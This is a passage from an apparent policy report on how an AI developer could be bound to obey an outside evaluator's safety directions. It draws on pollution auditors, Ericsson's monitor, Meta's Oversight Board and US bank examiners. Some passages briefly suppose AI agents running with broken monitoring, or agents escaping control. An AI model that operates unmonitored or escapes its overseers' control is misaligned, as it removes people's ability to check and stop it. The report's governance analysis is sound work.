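The nearest good experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution emissions. Over two years, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 plants and randomly placed about half under a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The new system assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to recheck some of their readings. In the second year, it also paid auditors more for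 accuracy.

Auditors under the old system often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they inspected reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

This is strong evidence that who chooses, pays and checks an inspector affects what the inspector reports, and some evidence that honest reports change conduct. It supports paying evaluators from a central fund, which Anthropic says it would eventually prefer. The US monitor system falls between the two systems in Gujarat, because prosecutors make the final choice but the company proposes the candidates and pays the monitor. The experiment does not show whether companies obey inspectors who recommend expensive changes. The researchers could also recheck a chimney with an instrument,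 whereas nobody has an equally reliable way to recheck a judgment about whether an AI developer's agents are safe.

### Consent under threat of prosecution

Ericsson agreed to follow a monitor's recommendations because the alternative was a criminal trial. Its promise was believable because it already faced a penalty, which the agreement suspended. An AI developer that faces no charges would have to create its own penalty, for instance by contract, and would need a reason to do so, since it could otherwise carry on as before.

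Ericsson's promise has some value as a precedent even though the company made it under threat. It shows that a large company can operate for years under a duty to adopt measures it has not yet seen, and that lawyers can draft such a duty with deadlines, objections and someone else to judge them. But it is weak evidence of how many companies would accept the duty if they could refuse. The policy of March 2026 suggests that few would, because it treats freedom from a monitor as a reward for companies that come forward.

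The companies also gave up less than an AI developer would. They were already obliged not to bribe officials or launder money, and the monitor recommended ways to comply. A developer that promised to follow an evaluator's directions might have to stop work that was legal. Anti-corruption monitors can also draw on decades of experience with payment controls and audits, so monitors and companies know roughly what a reasonable recommendation looks like.

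An AI developer could still end up in Ericsson's position after a serious incident, for example if it accepted a monitor to settle a government's case against it. It would then have a strong reason to keep its promise, but the promise would come after the harm and last only a few years.

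## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to accept an outside body's future decisions without a prosecutor requiring it to. In 2018 the company, then called Facebook, announced plans for an outside board to review its choices about which posts to remove. In a charter published in 2019, it promised to carry out the Oversight Board's rulings, though no one yet knew which posts they would concern.

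Most cases start when a user loses an appeal inside Meta and then appeals to the board. Meta can also refer cases. The board chooses which cases to hear, and a five-member panel usually decides each one.

### Rulings and recommendations

The Oversight Board's charter (2023) lets the board tell Meta to allow or remove a post, or to keep or drop a label such as a warning screen. These rulings are binding. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta may decline. Under the board's bylaws (2025), Meta has seven days to carry out a ruling and 60 days to respond publicly to a recommendation.

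A case from June 2026 shows the difference between the board's binding decisions and its recommendations. A user reported an AI-generated sexualised video on Instagram that impersonated a friend. Meta left the video up, and restricted it to adults only after the board raised the matter. The board ordered Meta to remove it. It also recommended that Meta treat all such impersonations as non-consensual and let users name trusted friends who can report abuse for them. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* explained that Meta had to remove the video but only had to respond to the recommendations.

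Meta agreed to be bound by the board's decisions on individual posts, with two exceptions. For the policies that govern billions of posts, it agreed only to follow the board's recommendations or explain why it didn't.

The first exception lets Meta decline to carry out a ruling if "implementation of a resolution could violate the law". When the board wants a post restored or left up, Meta's legal department checks whether the law requires Meta to block it. Meta can also declare a case ineligible beforehand on legal grounds, though it must give the board its reasons. The board cannot overrule Meta's lawyers, and "could violate" is easier to show than "would violate". The exception is still fairly narrow, because other lawyers can check a claim that a country's law forbids a post.

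The second exception concerns copies. If the same content remains elsewhere on Meta's platforms in a similar context, Meta must consider whether it is "technically and operationally feasible" to apply the ruling there too, but Meta itself judges feasibility. If 10,000 people have posted the same video, a ruling against it obliges Meta to remove one copy, and Meta decides whether it has the capacity to deal with the rest. Wccftech's *Facebook Reveals Details About Content Oversight Board* noted when the charter appeared that this limits the burden a ruling can place on the company.

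The procedure is also slow. The board has up to 90 days to select a case and aims to rule within another 90. With the seven days for carrying out the ruling, an appeal could take 187 days, more than three times as long as the 60-day stop. An expedited case takes at most 30 days, but only Meta, or the co-chairs with Meta's consent, can request one. Meta decides what happens to the post in the meantime.

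### The trust and its trustees

Meta put the board's funding into a Delaware purpose trust, which exists to serve a stated purpose rather than to benefit particular people. Delaware law gives great weight to the founder's wishes and lets the founder write them into the trust's documents, according to Business Law Today (2019). The trust owns a company that pays the board's members and staff, so they are not on Meta's payroll.

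Meta cannot take back its contributions to the trust. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, they and Meta jointly choose organisations that protect free expression to receive the remaining money. Meta promised $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

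The founders also tried to keep Meta from choosing its own judges. In *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), Facebook accepted that it should not name the whole board. It would pick a few initial members, who would help select the others, and the board would then lead the selection of later members. The trustees formally appoint members and can remove them early only for breaking the code of conduct, not for their rulings. The Oversight Board has said that Meta played no part in renewing its members' terms.

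| Device | Protection against Meta | What Meta can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Money already in the trust | Meta cannot withdraw it | Decline to add more |
| Board members | Trustees cannot remove them for their rulings | Choose the trustees who appoint them |
| Charter | Changes need a majority of the trustees and of the board | Block changes that the board wants |
| Bylaws on Meta's duties | Changes need the trustees' consent; cutting the board's authority also needs two-thirds of the board | Propose weaker terms |
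| Meta's content policies | None | Rewrite them |

Under the charter's amendment rule, Meta cannot take away the board's power over posts without the board's agreement. Anthropic's scaling policy lacks this kind of protection.

The trustees are a weaker point. Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* warned early on that the company and the trustees kept control of matters the board's independence depended on, including its budget and the appointment and removal of members. The Oversight Board's trust agreement (2026) lets Meta direct a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of any term. Meta can also do this during a period near the start of each renewed term. An amendment of December 2025 appears to have lengthened that period from six months to twelve. A renewed term lasts three years, so Meta can dismiss a trustee at will for half of it.

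Trustees are paid at least $200,000 a year, so a trustee who wants to keep the post has some reason not to annoy Meta. Because trustees cannot interfere in cases, that incentive probably affects who sits on the board in five years more than it affects any single ruling.

Facebook (2020) promised to respond publicly to the board's recommendations within 30 days, but the bylaws now allow 60. Some extra time may be reasonable for a complicated policy, but the change shows that the less protected terms can change in the company's favour.

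The legal force of the central promise is uncertain too. In the trust agreement, Meta says only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual posts. The bylaws give the trust agreement priority over the charter if the two conflict. Meta's lawyers could therefore argue that the trust agreement's weaker wording governs. The board could reply that the documents don't conflict, because a company can intend to do something it is also required to do.

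The board's charter sets no penalty if Meta disobeys a ruling and names no user or public authority that could sue over it. California, by contrast, can sue OpenAI over the memorandum between them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that the board's rulings "technically bind no one" and have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do.

### What Meta has obeyed and refused

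By May 2026, the board had issued more than 200 binding rulings in about five years and received over $280 million from Meta, according to Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026).

In September 2026 the board ruled on a deepfake video that imitated a Scottish councillor's face and voice to show him making a remark about refugees that he never made. Meta had left the video up because none of its "trusted partners", outside groups whose reports it takes especially seriously, had flagged it, and because Meta did not think it directly interfered with an election. Meta had not labelled the video as AI-generated because the uploader had not disclosed that it was. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) found that the video contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision. Infostart's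 *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reported that Meta then announced it would take the video down.

The promise made a difference in this case. Meta had considered the video and decided to keep it, then reversed that decision because the board disagreed. The same happened with the sexualised video in June.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the September decision and a second deepfake case, about a Muslim campaigner, came with nine recommendations. One was to use signs of AI manipulation to decide which user reports Meta should review first, and another was to widen the rules on manipulated images. These would change how Meta handles reports across its platforms, but Meta only had to respond to them, not adopt them.

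Meta's best-documented refusal dates from 2023. Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, had threatened political opponents with violence in a Facebook video. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts, arguing that suspending them would be inconsistent with its policies. The difficulty was political rather than technical, since a suspension risked a conflict with a government that had already barred 22 of the board's members from the country.

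Meta's response in that case followed the charter's distinction between binding orders and advice. Meta obeyed the board's order about one video but refused its advice about the man who posted it.

The board's most famous case, over Donald Trump's accounts, is harder to classify. In May 2021 the board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend him after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that the suspension had no end date. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension. Facebook complied even though the stakes were far higher than in a dispute over an ordinary post. But the board let Facebook choose the remedy, whereas an evaluator ordering a 60-day stop would set the remedy itself.

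Meta can also comply with a ruling in a way that reduces its effect. In August 2026 the board decided two cases about videos from India and Brazil that showed sexual harassment on buses. Meta had removed both, although the people who posted them were trying to raise awareness of the harassment. After the board intervened, Meta restored them with age limits and warning screens, but its systems would not recommend them. NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta* reported the board's objection that this could undermine campaigners. Similarly, an AI developer told to stop a training run could stop it and use the same machines for a slightly different one.

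Meta has followed some of the board's advisory recommendations that went well beyond single posts. In 2024 it agreed to change how it labels AI-generated and altered content, in line with the board's views, according to MediaPost.

The labelling problem continued, however. In March 2026 the board ruled that Meta should have put a "High Risk AI" label on a fake video of destroyed buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. According to The Indian Express' *AI deepfakes during war*, the board also recommended better detection tools and more consistent use of a technical standard for recording where an image came from, which Meta was applying unevenly even to content from its own AI tools. Meta can add one label in minutes, but detecting AI-generated video across Facebook and Instagram takes engineers, computing power and a tolerance for mistakes. Six months later, the board still called Meta's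 rules on such content inadequate.

The board tracks and publishes what Meta does with its recommendations. It is therefore measuring its own success, and it has an interest in showing that it is influential, but also in exposing Meta if the company ignores it.

Even an honestly reported implementation rate can be misleading, because it counts every recommendation equally. If Meta adopted eight of the nine recommendations from September and declined the one that would cost more than the other eight combined, its rate would be 89%. A recommendation to clarify a sentence in a policy counts as much as one to rebuild a detection system. Partial implementation adds to the problem, because somebody has to decide whether testing a new tool in one country counts as doing what the board asked. An AI evaluator that reported how many of its recommendations a developer had adopted would also need to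 report roughly how much each recommendation would cost to implement.

### Changing the rules the board applies

At the start of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end fact-checking in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. He described the earlier enforcement as too restrictive. In April, the board publicly and sharply criticised the changes and urged Meta to consider their "potential adverse effects".

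Meta did not need the board's approval for these changes, because the board only advises on policy. But the changes also affected the board's binding decisions. Under the charter, the board decides whether Meta's treatment of a post was consistent with Meta's policies and values, both of which Meta writes. If Meta starts to allow a kind of insult that it used to forbid, the board has less reason to order such posts removed, even though its formal powers are the same.

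Anthropic did something comparable when it rewrote a footnote about which thieves its security had to stop, which made its promise to pause easier to satisfy. An agreement requiring a developer to follow an evaluator's directions could fail in the same way if the evaluator is allowed to enforce only the developer's current safety policy.

The board does have some protection. The charter requires it to pay particular attention to human rights norms on free expression, and to treat its past decisions as highly persuasive when the facts and policies are similar. The board also interprets Meta's policies for itself. In the case of the Scottish councillor, more than a year after Meta loosened its rules on immigration, the board still found that a video about refugees broke the hate-speech policy, and Meta accepted that reading. But the human rights clause is mainly a reason to keep posts up, so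 it helps the board less when Meta permits something harmful.

### Funding after 2028

Meta continued to fund its Oversight Board after the board had publicly rebuked the company. Co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that in May 2026 Meta committed more money to keep the board running through 2028 and renewed its promises to refer difficult cases and answer recommendations. Neither Meta nor the board disclosed the amount.

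Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members that it might stop paying after that. The sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. Platformer linked the funding discussions to Meta's shift from human to automated moderation and to its need to save money for AI infrastructure.

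Meta could stop funding the Oversight Board without breaking a promise. The trust agreement does not require anyone to contribute more money, apart from some insurance costs. The trustees can recommend further funding, but Meta can accept or reject the recommendation in its "sole and absolute discretion".

The trust would still slow Meta's exit. With enough money in reserve, the board could keep issuing rulings for a while after Meta stopped paying, and Meta would have to obey them or refuse in public. This is an advantage over the arrangements in AI, where a developer can decline to renew an evaluator's contract. An evaluator with several years' money already in a trust could publish a harsh report without risking next year's salaries. The protection lasts only as long as the money, and a company that knows in advance when the money will run out can plan around that date.

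The board wants other work and has sought to advise AI companies. According to Tolomia, Meta has not moved forward with the idea, which would require changes to the board's legal documents. The trust's stated purpose already covers "one or more online platforms", but amending either the charter or the trust agreement requires Meta's consent, so Meta currently has a say in whether the board can take on other clients. Platformer reports that one option under discussion is a break with Meta, in which the trust would create a new body to serve other platforms.

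### The price of a ruling

A defender of Meta's promise can argue that such promises are not empty, because this one has lasted more than five years without a prosecutor or regulator to enforce it. It outlasted a change in Meta's politics and a public quarrel, and Meta carried out rulings it disagreed with. Meta also could have abandoned the promise in January 2025, when it was already rewriting its moderation rules, but did not.

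A sceptic would answer that Meta never had much to gain by breaking its promise. Suppose carrying out a ruling takes $1,000 of staff time. All 200 rulings would then have cost $200,000, while the 60-day stop in the earlier example costs the developer $600 million, or 3,000 times as much. As in the model, obeying cheap directions is weak evidence that a company would obey an expensive one.

Meta's $280 million for the board comes to about $1.4 million per ruling, not counting the board's recommendations. Meta chose the size of these payments and spread them over years. An evaluator, by contrast, would choose when to order a stop, and a single 60-day stop would cost more than twice as much as everything Meta had given the board by May 2026.

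The boundary between rulings and recommendations also supports the sceptic, because it falls almost exactly where obeying the board would start to burden Meta. An innocent explanation is that a panel that has studied one video knows a lot about that video but little about how a new rule would work in a hundred languages, so it may be sensible to leave general policy to the company. Both explanations are probably true, and the record can't show how much each matters, because Meta has never given the board binding power over anything very burdensome.

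A refusal to comply is also much easier to detect at Meta than at an AI developer. Anyone with the link can check whether a Facebook post is still up after the seven-day deadline for removing it, but few people outside an AI company can tell whether a training run has restarted.

The evidence therefore favours a limited version of the defender's view. A company can bind itself for years, without outside compulsion, to follow decisions it has not yet seen, provided each one is narrow, cheap and easy to check. The 60-day stop is none of these, so if an AI developer copied Meta's terms, an order to halt its largest training run would almost certainly be advisory, like the recommendations to rebuild Meta's detection systems. The developer would have 60 days to respond, so it could keep training until the stop was due to end and then publish its refusal.

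## Bank examiners and the limits on their discretion

When Anthropic gave six METR employees desks in its offices in October 2026, it compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The comparison overstates METR's authority. US bank examiners can press a bank to change how it lends, borrows and manages risk. Those changes cost the bank far more than it costs Meta to take down the individual posts it lets its Oversight Board rule on.

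Three federal agencies employ most of these examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises other state-chartered banks and the holding companies that own banks.

### From a vague phrase to an order

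The law lets these agencies act against an "unsafe or unsound practice" but does not define the term. Courts have often relied on an explanation given to Congress in 1966 by John Horne, who chaired the agency supervising savings institutions. He described conduct contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that might, if continued, cause "abnormal risk or loss or damage". In 1978 a federal appeals court held that Congress had left the "progressive definition" of such practices to the regulators, as the agencies recount in the Federal Register (2026). Anyone who opens a bank therefore accepts a duty to follow directions that nobody has written yet, which is much like making an open-ended promise.

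Examiners decide what the phrase means for a bank by reading its internal reports, questioning its managers and testing its controls. They and their agencies can then respond in several ways.

| Response | What the bank must do | Formal force |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | Nothing | None |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | Correct the problem and inform its board | Agencies require action, but an MRA is not an enforcement order |
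| Rating | Nothing directly, but a poor rating restricts its business | An official judgment |
| Memorandum of understanding | Take the steps it has agreed to | Informal enforcement |
| Cease-and-desist order | Stop the practice | Legally binding |
| Ending deposit insurance | Operate without it, or close | Legally binding |

The Federal Reserve also issues "matters requiring immediate attention" for more urgent problems.

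Most of the specific directions a bank receives are MRAs. The OCC and FDIC say that a bank must correct the problem described in an MRA, but that failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. To issue a binding order, the agency would have to show that the underlying conduct was unsafe or unsound, or that the bank had broken the law.

Banks usually comply anyway, because the agency that wrote the MRA also rates them and will examine them again. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can raise the price of the bank's deposit insurance and block it from buying a competitor.

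Fines matter less because they are small compared with the cost of stopping work. For reckless conduct that forms a pattern or causes a loss, the statute allows fines of up to $25,000 a day before adjustment for inflation. That is $1.5 million over 60 days, while the 60-day stop in the earlier example costs the developer $600 million. Fines are higher for knowing misconduct that causes a substantial loss, but the FDIC's power to end a bank's deposit insurance is a stronger threat, since few depositors would stay. An AI evaluator has nothing comparable to withdraw from a developer.

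The banking power closest to the 60-day stop is the temporary cease-and-desist order. A banking agency can issue an ordinary order only after notice and a hearing, unless the bank consents. If waiting would probably lead to insolvency, a large loss or harm to depositors, the agency can order the bank to stop immediately. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to set the order aside. This procedure would suit the dispute between the evaluator and the engineers better than Ericsson's procedure for objecting to its monitor, because the training run would stop first and a judge could hear the objection within days.

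### The 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Since 2019, Federal Reserve examiners had issued 54 findings of weaknesses to the bank and its holding company, and 31 were still open when the bank failed, not counting four on consumer protection. That was about three times as many open findings as at similar banks, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank.

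The central bank's own review lists every open finding with its date. Grouping them by subject shows what the examiners had been asking for.

| Subject | Open findings | Oldest opened | Age at failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems, data and information security | 13 | June 2019 | 45 months |
| Liquidity | 6 | November 2021 | 16 months |
| Board, internal audit and risk management | 3 | May 2022 | 9 months |
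| Interest-rate risk | 1 | November 2022 | Under 4 months |
| Lending, suppliers, money laundering and other subjects | 8 | February 2021 | 25 months |

Fifteen of the 31 findings had been open for more than a year. Some repairs take that long, so age alone doesn't prove that the bank was defying its examiners. But when the bank ran out of liquidity, six findings about liquidity were still open 16 months after the examiners raised them.

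Supervisors didn't escalate in time, partly because the bank's growth moved it from one team to another. It passed $100 billion in assets and joined the Federal Reserve's programme for large banks in February 2021. The new team soon found serious problems and in autumn 2021 considered rating the holding company's governance "Deficient-1". Officials decided they lacked the evidence, since the previous team had rated the company satisfactory only a few months earlier. They waited for another examination and announced the downgrade in August 2022.

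A rating that low creates a presumption that supervisors will take informal enforcement action, so they began drafting a memorandum of understanding. Several departments and the state regulator had to contribute, and some wanted to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed, 205 days after the downgrade.

Supervisors also told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting, although no written policy required this. In 2021 they warned the bank to expect a memorandum about its information technology, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Staffing was also tight, as the Federal Reserve's supervisory workforce shrank by 3% from 2016 to 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

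The Federal Reserve was judging itself in this review, which is an obvious weakness. Its staff had reason to blame a change of culture under earlier leaders, and the Federal Reserve admits that the effect of that change is hard to measure. The Federal Reserve (2023) also says in the preface that it wrote the review with hindsight, in less than seven weeks. But the dates of the findings and the unfinished memorandum do not depend on anyone's memory.

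Critics of bank supervision interpret the same record differently. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) complained of "examination-as-management consulting" and argued that supervisors already had considerable powers but used them on the wrong problems. The table gives this some support. Only seven of the 31 open findings directly concerned liquidity or interest rates, the two risks that brought the bank down, and the one about interest rates came 115 days before the bank failed. But the findings about the board and risk management also mattered, because better directors might have dealt with both risks.

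Both explanations can be true, since examiners can spend too much time on password controls and also be too timid about liquidity. For an AI developer, the case shows that an evaluator's right to give directions achieves little if the evaluator hesitates to use it. If an evaluator had to gather the kind of proof these supervisors thought they needed, that could easily take the whole 60 days.

### Private orders and rare appeals

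Bankers more often complain that examiners have too much freedom. Examination reports and ratings are confidential, and a bank normally may not publish them even to protest. The Federal Reserve made an exception for Silicon Valley Bank, releasing its papers on the bank after it failed. The OCC did not publish its internal manual on matters requiring attention until August 2026, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

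Regulators defend the secrecy by arguing that a leaked finding could start a run on a bank that would otherwise have recovered. This is a good reason to keep some findings private. But secrecy also prevents a bank from pointing out that examiners excused the same practice at another bank, and it keeps the public from seeing rules develop. One commenter on the 2025 proposal argued that MRAs had moved decisions from public rulemaking to the private supervision of individual banks. The American Action Forum similarly argues that informal findings often work as "de facto mandates".

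A bank that thinks its examiner is wrong can appeal. A 1994 law required each agency to create an independent internal appeals process and to protect banks that use it from retaliation. The law professor Julie Andersen Hill found in *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015) that banks seldom used these processes. Few appeals could mean that examiners are usually right, or that the two sides settle their differences in conversation, as supervisors say they often do. They could also mean that banks don't expect an agency to overturn its own decision, or don't want to antagonise an examiner who will rate them again next year.

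Retaliation is hard to prove, because a harsher rating after an appeal might be revenge or might mean the bank has got worse. Examiners have to judge qualities such as how well a bank is managed, so an honest judgment and a vindictive one can look the same on paper. A ban on retaliation therefore probably reassures banks less than having a different team do the next examination.

There is better evidence that the result of an examination depends on who conducts it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares federal and state supervisors, who by rule take turns examining the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. The comparison is fair because the schedule did not depend on a bank's condition. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did.

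The researchers also found that more banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones, so the stricter supervisors may have been more accurate. The differences in ratings therefore may not mean, as a banker could argue, that ratings are arbitrary. Banks can also switch supervisors, within limits, by changing their charter, which raises the same worry as letting an AI developer choose an agreeable evaluator.

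### Lawful customers

The most bitter dispute is over "debanking", in which banks close or refuse accounts for lawful customers, allegedly under pressure from regulators. Examiners used to consider a bank's "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity would drive away customers or investors. Critics said this let officials discourage any business they disliked without showing that it threatened the bank's finances.

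The best-documented example involves cryptocurrency. In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC sent banks about two dozen letters, many of which asked them to pause or not expand crypto-related activities. The public saw the letters only after a research firm working for the crypto exchange Coinbase sued to obtain them. The FDIC had not written a rule against crypto, but a bank that received such a letter could hardly treat it as mere advice. These letters are more like the 60-day stop than an MRA about record-keeping is, except that some set no end date for the pause.

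The FDIC had some reason for caution. Two banks with many crypto customers, Silvergate and Signature, collapsed in March 2023, although bad management and the wider panic also contributed. The stronger objection is that if the agency thought the activity was dangerous, it could have published its reasons and let banks contest them.

Courts have occasionally stopped regulators from stretching the standard. In 1981 a federal appeals court rejected a regulator's argument that a savings association had acted unsafely because the public might lose confidence in the fairness of its contracts with customers. The court wrote that accepting this reasoning "would result in open-ended supervision", and it required a connection to financial soundness. An AI evaluator whose contract covered "safety" without defining it could stretch the term in the same way, for example by telling a developer to drop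 a lawful customer whose politics it found alarming.

### Narrower standards in 2026

The Trump administration's regulators have sided with the banks. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that examiners would no longer consider reputation risk, and it later proposed to write that into regulation, according to its *Regulatory Developments*. In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed their own definition of an unsafe or unsound practice. They issued the final rule on 27 August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November.

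The two agencies may now call a practice unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and either has caused material financial harm or is "likely" to. Likely harm to the deposit insurance fund also counts. The standard for an MRA is lower, and examiners may issue one if harm "could reasonably be expected" under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, or if the bank has broken a banking law.

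Anything milder is a supervisory observation. Examiners may not demand a plan in response to an observation, track whether the bank acts on it, or turn it into an MRA just because the bank keeps ignoring it. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) presents observations as a way for examiners to share their expertise while leaving the decision to the bank. Observations are therefore only recommendations, whereas an MRA is in practice a direction, even though it doesn't have the legal form of one.

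Opponents of the rule argued that it is often too late to prevent harm once it is likely, and that the standard does not cover dangers that are improbable but very large. Suppose an AI contract had a similar clause, and the unmonitored agents in the 60-day example had a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage would be $1 billion, well above the $600 million cost of stopping, but the evaluator could not order the stop because the damage would not be likely.

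The agencies reply that an MRA does not require harm to be likely. They believe examiners could have issued one to Silicon Valley Bank under the new standard, since a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. They are probably right, but the bank's supervisors did issue MRAs and then failed to escalate. The new rule makes escalation on safety grounds harder by requiring likely harm.

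The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). In *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Aiken and Williams (2025) first told staff to focus on timely, proportionate action. Guynn and Williams (2026) replaced that document in April with *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*. Enforcement on safety grounds now requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", although the vice chair for supervision may allow exceptions, according to Orrick (2026).

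Sullivan & Cromwell notes that, under the same guidance, a bank that finds its own serious problem and promptly starts a reasonable repair will usually receive an observation instead of an MRA. This rewards honesty, which is important when examiners depend on what the bank tells them. In the 60-day dispute, it would also favour the engineers if they had reported the broken monitoring themselves and already begun their one-week repair.

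The regulators disagree about whether to use numerical thresholds. The OCC and FDIC refused to define "likely" as a percentage or "material" as a sum of money, because a figure would give a false sense of precision. The Federal Reserve is developing quantitative tests, such as whether an estimated loss would leave a bank with too little capital to count as well capitalised. Banks can base such estimates on decades of loss records. AI evaluators have little comparable data on agents escaping control, so the result of a numerical test would depend mostly on its assumptions.

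Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the new principles would "sharpen" supervision (Fortune, 2025). Her predecessor, Michael Barr, warned against weakening supervision in a speech the same day. The OCC expects banks to save more than $100 million a year because it will issue fewer matters requiring attention (MRAs). It concedes that examiners might notice some dangers later than they do now, but thinks this unlikely.

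It is too early to tell who is right. The FDIC is reviewing its older findings and will either turn them into MRAs or close them. When Consumer Finance Monitor described the rule, the OCC had not announced what it would do with its own. A fall in the number of findings would not settle the argument, because both sides predict one.

### Reasons, appeals, rotation and review

The new rule improves one protection that even supporters of strong supervision should welcome. Examiners must tell a bank the basis for an MRA and support it with "objective facts and sound reasoning". A bank needs to know the grounds for a decision to appeal it sensibly. Having to write the reasons down may also stop examiners from acting on a hunch alone. The danger is that examiners will come to be expected to prove their concerns rather than just explain them, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors felt they were.

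The agencies are changing their appeals processes too. The FDIC published new guidelines in January 2026, and the OCC proposed a new process in February. For an AI evaluator, the most important choice is who hears appeals. Someone at METR reviewing a colleague's order might favor the colleague, just as a bank regulator's internal panel might favor its examiners, while a committee appointed by the developer might favor the developer.

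Rotation guards against examiners growing too close to the people they examine. A related rule bars senior examiners from taking a job with a bank they recently oversaw until a year after they leave the agency. But after a rotation, the new team needs time to learn, and Silicon Valley Bank suffered as a result. Its new supervisors saw what their predecessors had missed, then hesitated for months to contradict them. Replacing only half the team at a time would reduce the delay.

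Outside review mostly comes after a disaster. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance on weighing future risks alongside current financial results. Nobody opens a similar inquiry when an overcautious examiner prevents a profitable loan. Reviewers who look only at failures will find examiners who were too lenient and miss those who were too strict. A fairer system would also check a random sample of ordinary directions, including those the company obeyed without complaint.

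### Six researchers and a bank's resident team

METR's position at Anthropic resembles a bank examiner's mainly in what METR's employees can see. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks have resident teams, rotating staff and decades of practice. He said six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Global Security Mag).

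He is right about the workload, but more examiners alone would not close the gap. At the end of 2022 the Federal Reserve had 15 full-time employees supervising Silicon Valley Bank, out of 20 approved positions, and the bank still failed.

The larger difference is legal. Examiners have access by statute, and a bank cannot end it after a harsh report, whereas METR has access through an agreement with Anthropic. METR's researchers cannot issue an MRA or lower a rating, and they have no agency behind them that can order a stop. Press accounts of the agreement also do not mention a waiting period before a METR researcher could take a job at Anthropic.

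METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, a power that examiners generally lack. But Anthropic has a right to redact, which it used in a separate METR study in November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. "We redacted a lot," wrote Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

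If examiners had published their six liquidity findings in November 2021, Silicon Valley Bank might have fixed the weaknesses under public pressure, or its depositors might have withdrawn their money 16 months earlier than they did. The risk of a run is the main argument for keeping bank examinations secret, and it doesn't apply to Anthropic, which has no depositors. If Anthropic's monitoring were broken, METR could tell the public so and withhold the technical details, which could help an attacker, until the repair was finished.

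## How much of its judgment a Delaware company can sign away

If Anthropic promised to obey METR's safety directions and then refused one, METR would have to ask a court to enforce the promise, because no statute gives METR the power to enforce its directions. The court might first have to decide whether Anthropic's directors had the power to make that promise.

Delaware law would largely determine whether an AI developer can bind itself to follow an evaluator's future directions. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware public benefit corporations, and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. Elon Musk's xAI was first incorporated in Nevada, where the rules may differ. The contract could be interpreted under another state's law if it said so, but Delaware law would still govern what a Delaware board may agree to. No court appears to have ruled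 on a promise to obey an AI evaluator, so Delaware's cases apply only by analogy.

### Agreeing to an answer in advance

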